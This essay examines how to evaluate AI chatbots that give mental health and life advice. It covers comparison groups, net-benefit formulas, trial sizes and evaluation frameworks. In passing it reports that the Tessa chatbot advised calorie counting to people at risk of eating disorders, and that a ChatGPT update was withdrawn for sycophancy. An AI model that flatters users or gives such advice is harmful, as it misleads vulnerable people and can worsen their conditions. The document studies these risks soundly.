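In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, decided to close its helpline, where staff and volunteers answered questions, and direct people to other resources, including an eating-disorder chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had designed Tessa to give prewritten replies. In a trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) found that concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more among women offered Tessa than among those on a waiting list.

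Days before the helpline was due to close, an activist reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories, weigh herself every week and eat less to lose weight. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse, and the charity took Tessa offline. The company that ran the chatbot had added generative AI since the trial, so the trial's results no longer applied to the version people were using.

Friends and diet books also recommend counting calories. But people who contact an eating disorder charity have reason to expect better advice, and previously they could have reached a trained volunteer. Nobody knows how many users received the advice or whether it made them ill.

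### When one adviser has millions of users

Even if a popular chatbot gives advice no worse than the average friend's, a fault in it can affect everyone who asks about the same problem, while one friend's bad advice can harm only a few people.

Suppose a million people have a problem, and each has a 1% chance of getting seriously bad advice. On average, 10,000 of them will get it, whoever the adviser is. But the actual number can be higher or lower, and its standard deviation is

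√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of people, p is the chance of bad advice, and ρ is the correlation between one person getting bad advice and another getting it. If a million friends make mistakes independently, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 100, so the number will almost always be close to 10,000. If everyone asks the same chatbot and ρ is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 10,000. One version of the chatbot might then give bad advice to very few people, and the next to 30,000.

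Friends' mistakes are not fully independent either, because people in the same culture share beliefs, such as the idea that it is always good to talk about a trauma straight away. A bestselling book is more like a chatbot, since every copy contains the same mistakes.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had relied too much on users' immediate feedback. Cheng and colleagues warn that companies have little reason to reduce flattery, because users like it and come back for more.

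Small effects also matter more when a chatbot has many users. Suppose flattery lowers everyone's satisfaction with their social life by the 0.20 standard deviations that Ibrahim and colleagues found. If scores follow a bell curve, the share of people below what used to be the bottom 10% would rise to about 14%. Among a million regular users, that is 40,000 more people who are that dissatisfied. Small benefits add up in the same way, so having many users makes it more important to know a chatbot's average effect but doesn't make that effect harmful.

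A company can monitor one model and correct it for everyone, which is the best reply to worries about scale. Nobody can do that for the advice friends give, and a publisher can't change books it has already sold. During a pilot of their study, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the chatbot making conversations more emotional than necessary, so they changed its instructions in every version before the main trial. Outsiders can check models too. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes a 2026 study that tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations with vulnerable users. The chatbots sometimes reinforced harmful patterns of thinking, but developers can repeat the test after each update.

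Monitoring works only for problems that someone looks for. Reading transcripts can reveal a dangerous reply about suicide, but not a slow decline in how much people enjoy their friends' company, which took a three-week trial with a control group to find. A company that tracked only ratings and return visits would probably have concluded that the flattering model was better.

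## What should AI guidance be compared with?

The right comparison for AI guidance depends on who wants to know and what they will do with the answer. The choice can greatly change the measured effect. In the meta-analysis *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, group therapy had a large effect (0.89) compared with waiting lists or minimal attention, but no clear effect compared with usual care or other active treatments.

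An expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health thought that the best comparison is the one that serves the main purpose of the trial (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*). The panel disagreed with researchers' often-held view that a demanding control group is the mark of a good trial. It also thought that many disputes about control groups are really disputes about the trial's purpose.

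### Four comparisons for four questions

One reason to compare AI guidance with no help is that many users would otherwise get none. Some have nobody to ask, and others have friends but wouldn't tell them about this problem. Someone awake at 3 a.m. after a quarrel wants to know whether typing to a chatbot is better than lying there. This is also the only comparison that shows whether the guidance has any effect, since a chatbot can match a self-help book that is itself useless. Its weakness is that almost any sympathetic attention might do better than no help.

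Others would compare AI with the best help available. *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices* recommends basing the choice of comparison treatment on current standards of care and the best evidence on what works. The strongest reason for doing this with AI is that chatbots may displace good help. A health service that plans to replace its lay counsellors with a chatbot needs to know what its patients would lose.

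But few people get the best help. The American Diabetes Prevention Program, a year-long course on diet and exercise, works well, yet only 2.4% of eligible adults take part (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention*). An app that did somewhat worse than the course could still help many of the other 97.6%.

A third option is to have a person spend as long with the user as the chatbot does. Being listened to can help by itself, so a developer may want to know whether the chatbot offers anything that a friendly stranger doesn't. To make this comparison as fair as they could, Shi and colleagues gave the strangers and the AI the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic. The human conversations were expensive because each needed a listener as well as someone with an experience to share. They assigned 1,069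 people to human conversations and ended up with 415 they could analyse.

Researchers can save money by having the control group use a machine too. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played online word games such as Wordle while the others talked to Replika, a companion chatbot. This comparison tests whether the chatbot is better than a pleasant daily habit, but not whether it is better than a person.

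Finally, researchers can compare AI guidance with what its users would have done without it. Some would have done nothing, and others would have turned to a friend, a book or a counsellor. A regulator needs this comparison to judge whether chatbots have left the public better or worse off.

| Compared with | What the result shows | Who most needs it |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Whether the guidance does anything | A user with nowhere else to turn |
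| The best available help | What people lose if AI replaces it | A health service |
| Equal human attention | Whether the chatbot adds anything to being listened to | A developer |
| What users would have done | Whether users are better off because AI exists | A regulator |

If a user has another source of help, AI guidance should be compared with that particular source. A user's sister, for example, might give good advice or might make things worse.

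### The net benefit of AI guidance

The comparison with the mix can be written as a formula:

net benefit = effect of AI − Σ (share who would have used option k × effect of option k)

Σ means the sum over all the options, and every effect is measured against no help. The table shows two cases with invented figures, in which AI has an effect of 0.30.

| Option | Effect | Share of users, first case | Share of users, second case |
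|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| Friend | 0.10 | 30% | 30% |
| Self-help book | 0.25 | 15% | 20% |
| Lay counsellor | 0.50 | 5% | 30% |
| **Average effect of the alternatives** | | **0.09** | **0.23** |
| **Net benefit of AI** | | **0.21** | **0.07** |

The chatbot is equally good in both cases, but its net benefit is three times as large in the first. If 60% of users would otherwise have seen a lay counsellor and the rest would have done nothing, the net benefit would be zero.

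These averages include both users who gain and users who lose. In the first case, the half of users who would have done nothing gain 0.30 each, while the 5% who would have seen a counsellor lose 0.20 each.

The effect of a friend is the least certain number because no trial has measured it. If it were 0.30 instead of 0.10, the net benefit would fall to 0.15 in the first case and to 0.01 in the second. Most of the effects in earlier sections can't go directly into the formula, because researchers measured them against waiting lists, usual care or something else, and waiting lists tend to inflate effects.

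Economists met the same problem with Head Start, the large public preschool programme for poor American children. *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (Kline and Walters, 2016) reports that Head Start draws about a third of its children from competing preschools, many of which also receive public money. The paper distinguishes the effect of offering a place, the effect of attending compared with the child's next best alternative, and the effect of attending compared with no programme. It finds that Head Start raised test scores more for children who would not otherwise have gone to preschool.

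AI may also affect people differently depending on what they would have done without it, so the formula should ideally use a separate effect of AI for each group. People who would have gone to a counsellor may have worse problems than people who would have done nothing, and may gain more or less than 0.30 from a chatbot.

Head Start also shows that displaced help isn't always wasted. When a child leaves another subsidised preschool, the public saves money, and counting those savings pushed the programme's estimated benefits well above its costs. Similarly, when lay counsellors have long queues, each user who chooses a chatbot may free a place for someone who would otherwise have had no help. In the second case, that would add back 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 for each chatbot user, for a total of 0.22. If the counsellors lose their jobs instead, nothing is added back.

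Many people use a chatbot as well as talking to a friend, so the formula should count only the help they gave up because of the chatbot. A chatbot can also lead people to other help. If it persuaded 10% of its users to see a counsellor they would not otherwise have seen, that would add another 0.05.

### How to find out what people would have done

The shares are hard to learn because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the chatbot. They also vary by problem, since someone with a tax worry and someone with a broken heart can turn to different sources of help. The shares change over time too. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, after five minutes with an AI, people who had originally wanted a human rated AI's emotional support as highly as those who favored AI had rated it beforehand. People who get used to asking a chatbot may stop thinking of their friends as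 an alternative.

Surveys are the cheapest way to find out what people would do without a chatbot. Most existing surveys ask whether people have somebody to talk to, not whether they would have talked to that person. A better survey would catch people just before they send a question to a chatbot and ask what they would do if the chatbot were unavailable. The answers would still be guesses, and people may be too ashamed to say "nothing" or may overestimate how likely they are to call a therapist.

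Chatbot outages let researchers observe what people do instead of relying on what they say. If a popular chatbot fails without warning for an evening, researchers could check whether helplines get more calls than on similar evenings, or whether more people post on advice forums. But many users will switch to another chatbot or wait until the next day, and nobody records most conversations with friends. An evening is also too short to find and read a book. Paying people to give up AI for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did, solves some of these problems, although people who accept the money may not be typical.

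A better method is randomised encouragement. Researchers take a large group of people, choose half at random and encourage them to use a chatbot for personal problems, for example with a free subscription. Everyone remains free to do what they like. Suppose the researchers then find the following, again with invented figures:

| Used in the past month for a personal problem | Encouraged | Not encouraged |
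|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 45% | 25% |
| Friend | 54% | 60% |
| Self-help book | 10% | 12% |
| Lay counsellor | 5% | 6% |

Chatbot use rose by 20 percentage points and conversations with friends fell by 6, so 30% of the extra chatbot users (6 / 20) gave up talking to a friend. By the same calculation, 10% gave up a book and 5% a counsellor. If no one gave up more than one kind of help, the other 55% gave up nothing.

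The same trial can estimate the net benefit without any of these shares. If well-being is 0.04 standard deviations higher in the encouraged group, and encouragement raised chatbot use by 20 percentage points, the benefit per extra user is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20 standard deviations. Levitt used this calculation for the coin tosses, and it has the same weakness here. If the encouragement itself cheers people up slightly, dividing by 0.20 multiplies that error by five.

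The result also applies only to people whom the encouragement sways. It leaves out those who would use a chatbot anyway, whom a regulator may worry about most. To study this group, a company could pick some existing users at random and, when they raise a personal problem, suggest that they first talk to a friend or try a particular workbook. Nobody would lose access, and the company already has enough users to detect small effects.

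### Trials with several alternatives

A trial can also assign people to AI, a self-help book, a lay counsellor or nothing. This would measure most of the effects needed for the formula in the same population and in the same way. Adding a group of people who do whatever they normally would, and then report what they did, would also measure the effect of the usual mix of options.

*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a small trial of this design that randomly assigned Afghan women to an hour with GPT-4, an hour with a "supportive listener" or a waiting list. Comparing the two conversation groups shows what GPT-4 adds to simple listening, while comparing either group with the waiting list shows whether that kind of conversation helps more than waiting. But each conversation group had only about 20 women. A trial this small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference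 only if the true effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is close to the average effect of depression therapy against a waiting list.

### How much worse is still good enough?

When good help already exists, it may be enough to show that a cheap chatbot isn't much worse, which is the purpose of a non-inferiority trial such as SUMMIT. The closest example for AI is a trial of the Diabetes Prevention Program. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025), researchers randomly referred 368 adults at risk of diabetes either to an automated app or to remote classes led by a human coach. The app tracked people's activity and weight and learned which messages got them to act, but it was not a chatbot.

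After a year, 31.7% of the app group had met targets for weight, exercise or blood sugar, compared with 31.9% of the coached group. The researchers had decided in advance to call the app non-inferior if they could rule out a disadvantage of 15 percentage points. They ruled out a disadvantage larger than 8.2 points, so the app met that standard. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) announced the result.

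The 15-point margin was generous. Abusamaan and colleagues expected 30% to 40% of each group to succeed, but they planned the trial for 50% because that assumption requires the largest sample. Fifteen points is less than a third of 50% but almost half of 31.9%, so an app with a true success rate of only 17% would have been within the margin.

A good margin depends on how much the human help achieves compared with no help, and this trial had no untreated group. Suppose 20% of people would have met the targets anyway. The coaches' benefit would then be about 12 points, and the app could do worse than no help and still fall within a 15-point margin. The trial couldn't rule out that the app was 8.2 points worse than the coaches, which would be about two-thirds of their benefit.

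The trial compared referrals, so the result also depends on how many people took up the offer. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that 93% of the app group started and 64% finished, compared with 83% and 50% of the coached group. Yet slightly fewer people in the app group lost at least 5% of their weight (17% compared with 20%). The app may have made up for a weaker effect by keeping more people involved, though the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. The effect of a referral is what matters to a health service, but the effect of attending matters more to someone who is sure to attend every class.

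A common rule is to set the margin at no more than half of the established benefit. If a lay counsellor has an effect of 0.50, the margin would be 0.25, and a trial would need about 250 people in each group to show that a chatbot keeps at least half the benefit. If a book has an effect of 0.25, the margin would be 0.125, and the trial would need about 1,000 people in each group. That trial should also include a group that gets no help, because the book might not work for the people in it, as happened with the programmes in REEACT.

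The best alternative can change during a trial. One doctor who rated Mathioudakis and colleagues' paper for a medical alert service commented that the real question was how either programme compared with the new weight-loss drugs.

### When people choose for themselves

Trials usually assign people to a kind of help they may not want, whereas most people who use chatbots in real life have chosen them. Shi and colleagues asked everyone for a preference before assigning them at random, so they could show that whether people want AI support affects how they rate it.

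A preference trial can randomly assign people either to choose their help or to have it chosen for them. If the choosers do better than people who were assigned the help they wanted, being able to choose has some value of its own. But researchers can't simply compare people who chose AI with people who chose a counsellor, because the two groups may have started with different problems.

### How many people a trial needs

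To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. An effect of 0.3 requires about 175 people per group, 0.2 requires 390 and 0.1 requires 1,570. Halving the effect makes the trial four times as large. In the two invented cases above, a trial comparing AI with the mix would need about 360 people per group to detect a net benefit of 0.21, and 3,200 to detect one of 0.07.

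Researchers also have to allow for people who stop answering. Abusamaan and colleagues needed 138 people in each group and recruited 184 because they expected to lose a quarter.

Encouragement trials need even more participants, because most people in both groups behave as they would have anyway. If encouragement raises use by 20 percentage points and each extra user gains a net 0.20 standard deviations, the groups differ by 0.04 standard deviations, and detecting that takes about 9,800 people in each group. A trial that size is impractical for most universities but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

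None of these trials is large enough to study suicides or psychotic episodes. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, recommend a system like the one for drugs, in which national centres pool reports of side effects. It would need shared definitions of a harmful event and thresholds for reviewing a chatbot again or withdrawing it. Such reports can reveal a new kind of harm quickly, but researchers would still need the linked usage and medical records described earlier to find out how common that harm is.

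### Problems peculiar to chatbots

It is hard to keep a control group away from chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used them for mental health, though some of these surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. If the help works equally well for everyone who uses it,

measured effect = true effect × (share using it in the AI group − share using it in the control group)

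If the true effect is 0.30, and 80% of the AI group and 30% of the control group use a chatbot, the measured effect will be only 0.15, and the trial will need about 700 people per group instead of 175. Researchers can ask the control group not to use chatbots, as Kuta and colleagues did, but some will use them anyway. Leaving those people out of the analysis would be a mistake, because they may be the ones who are struggling most. It is better to record and report chatbot use in both groups.

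Whether chatbot use in the control group is a problem depends on the purpose of the trial. A regulator who wants to know how chatbots have affected people needs a control group that doesn't use them. A developer testing a new model doesn't need one, because most of its users would otherwise use the old model or a competitor's. As chatbots become more common, the advice people ordinarily get will increasingly include advice from chatbots.

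Models also change faster than trials can finish. The diabetes trial enrolled its first participants in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and its results appeared in October 2025. Many researchers make this worse by not reporting which version they tested. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which tested closed models without giving enough detail to identify the version.

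Researchers can handle model updates in two ways. They can fix one version for the whole trial, as Luettgau and colleagues did with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but few people may still be using that version when the results are published. Or they can let the chatbot update as it does for the public, and test the service rather than the model, but a disappointing average might then combine results from a good version and a bad one. A long-running trial could combine the two approaches by keeping the same control conditions and adding a new group for each major model, with enough overlap between groups to compare the models directly.

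Even the right model may behave differently in a trial. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, GPT-4o followed instructions the researchers had written, and the ones that emphasised safety made it give fewer suggestions. The researchers also told participants to treat the advice with caution and gave them details of mental health services. The public ChatGPT has its own instructions, which users can't see and OpenAI can change at any time. Testing the public product avoids this mismatch, but researchers have less control over safety and can't be sure that every participant got the same chatbot.

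### Do the published frameworks help?

Several groups have proposed ways to evaluate health chatbots. In 2025 Yining Hua and colleagues suggested that developers test a mental health chatbot in three stages. They would first test its replies without patients, then run a pilot to see whether people use it, and finally run a clinical trial to see whether it reduces symptoms. This order is sensible because inexpensive tests without patients can stop a dangerous chatbot before it reaches anyone.

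Only 16% of studies of chatbots based on large language models tested clinical efficacy, according to *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*. Of the 27 studies of language models in mental healthcare that the paper reviewed, 18 had no control group.

But a chatbot can reach the top tier by beating a waiting list and still be worse than the book its users would otherwise have read. The tiers also end at public release, when rare harms appear and the model starts to change. At least one more tier is needed, in which researchers compare the released product with what people would otherwise do and keep monitoring for harm. For life guidance, the third tier should also measure progress on people's own problems, since many users have no symptoms to reduce.

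*Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation* (Hua, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for health chatbots in general. Golden and Aboujaoude describe it as 271 questions in three tiers. The first tier covers safety, privacy and fairness, the second trustworthiness and usefulness, and the third design and operation. A checklist this detailed can expose faults that a trial would miss, such as careless handling of private data, but it can't show whether users' lives improve.

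Golden and Aboujaoude also reviewed seven frameworks for mental health chatbots, including their own. One, the Thera-Turing Test, does compare AI with people by having judges rate conversations without knowing whether a therapist or an AI wrote the replies. That is a demanding standard for conversation quality, but the judges' approval is poor evidence that users benefit, and most users wouldn't otherwise talk to a therapist. None of the seven specifies a system for tracking harmful events after release.

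Golden and Aboujaoude propose a shared framework that an international group would keep up to date. Each evaluation would apply only to a named version of a model, and a major update would trigger a new evaluation. This deals well with changes to models, and their reporting system would help with rare harms, but the proposal does much less to settle which alternative a chatbot has to match. A public register of evaluations could also help settle this if every entry had to state what the control group received and how many of its members used a chatbot anyway.

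Developers of general chatbots have little obligation to run any of these trials. Golden and Aboujaoude note that many American state laws on mental health chatbots don't cover general chatbots, because their makers don't market them for mental health. By November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled medical devices, none of them for mental health.
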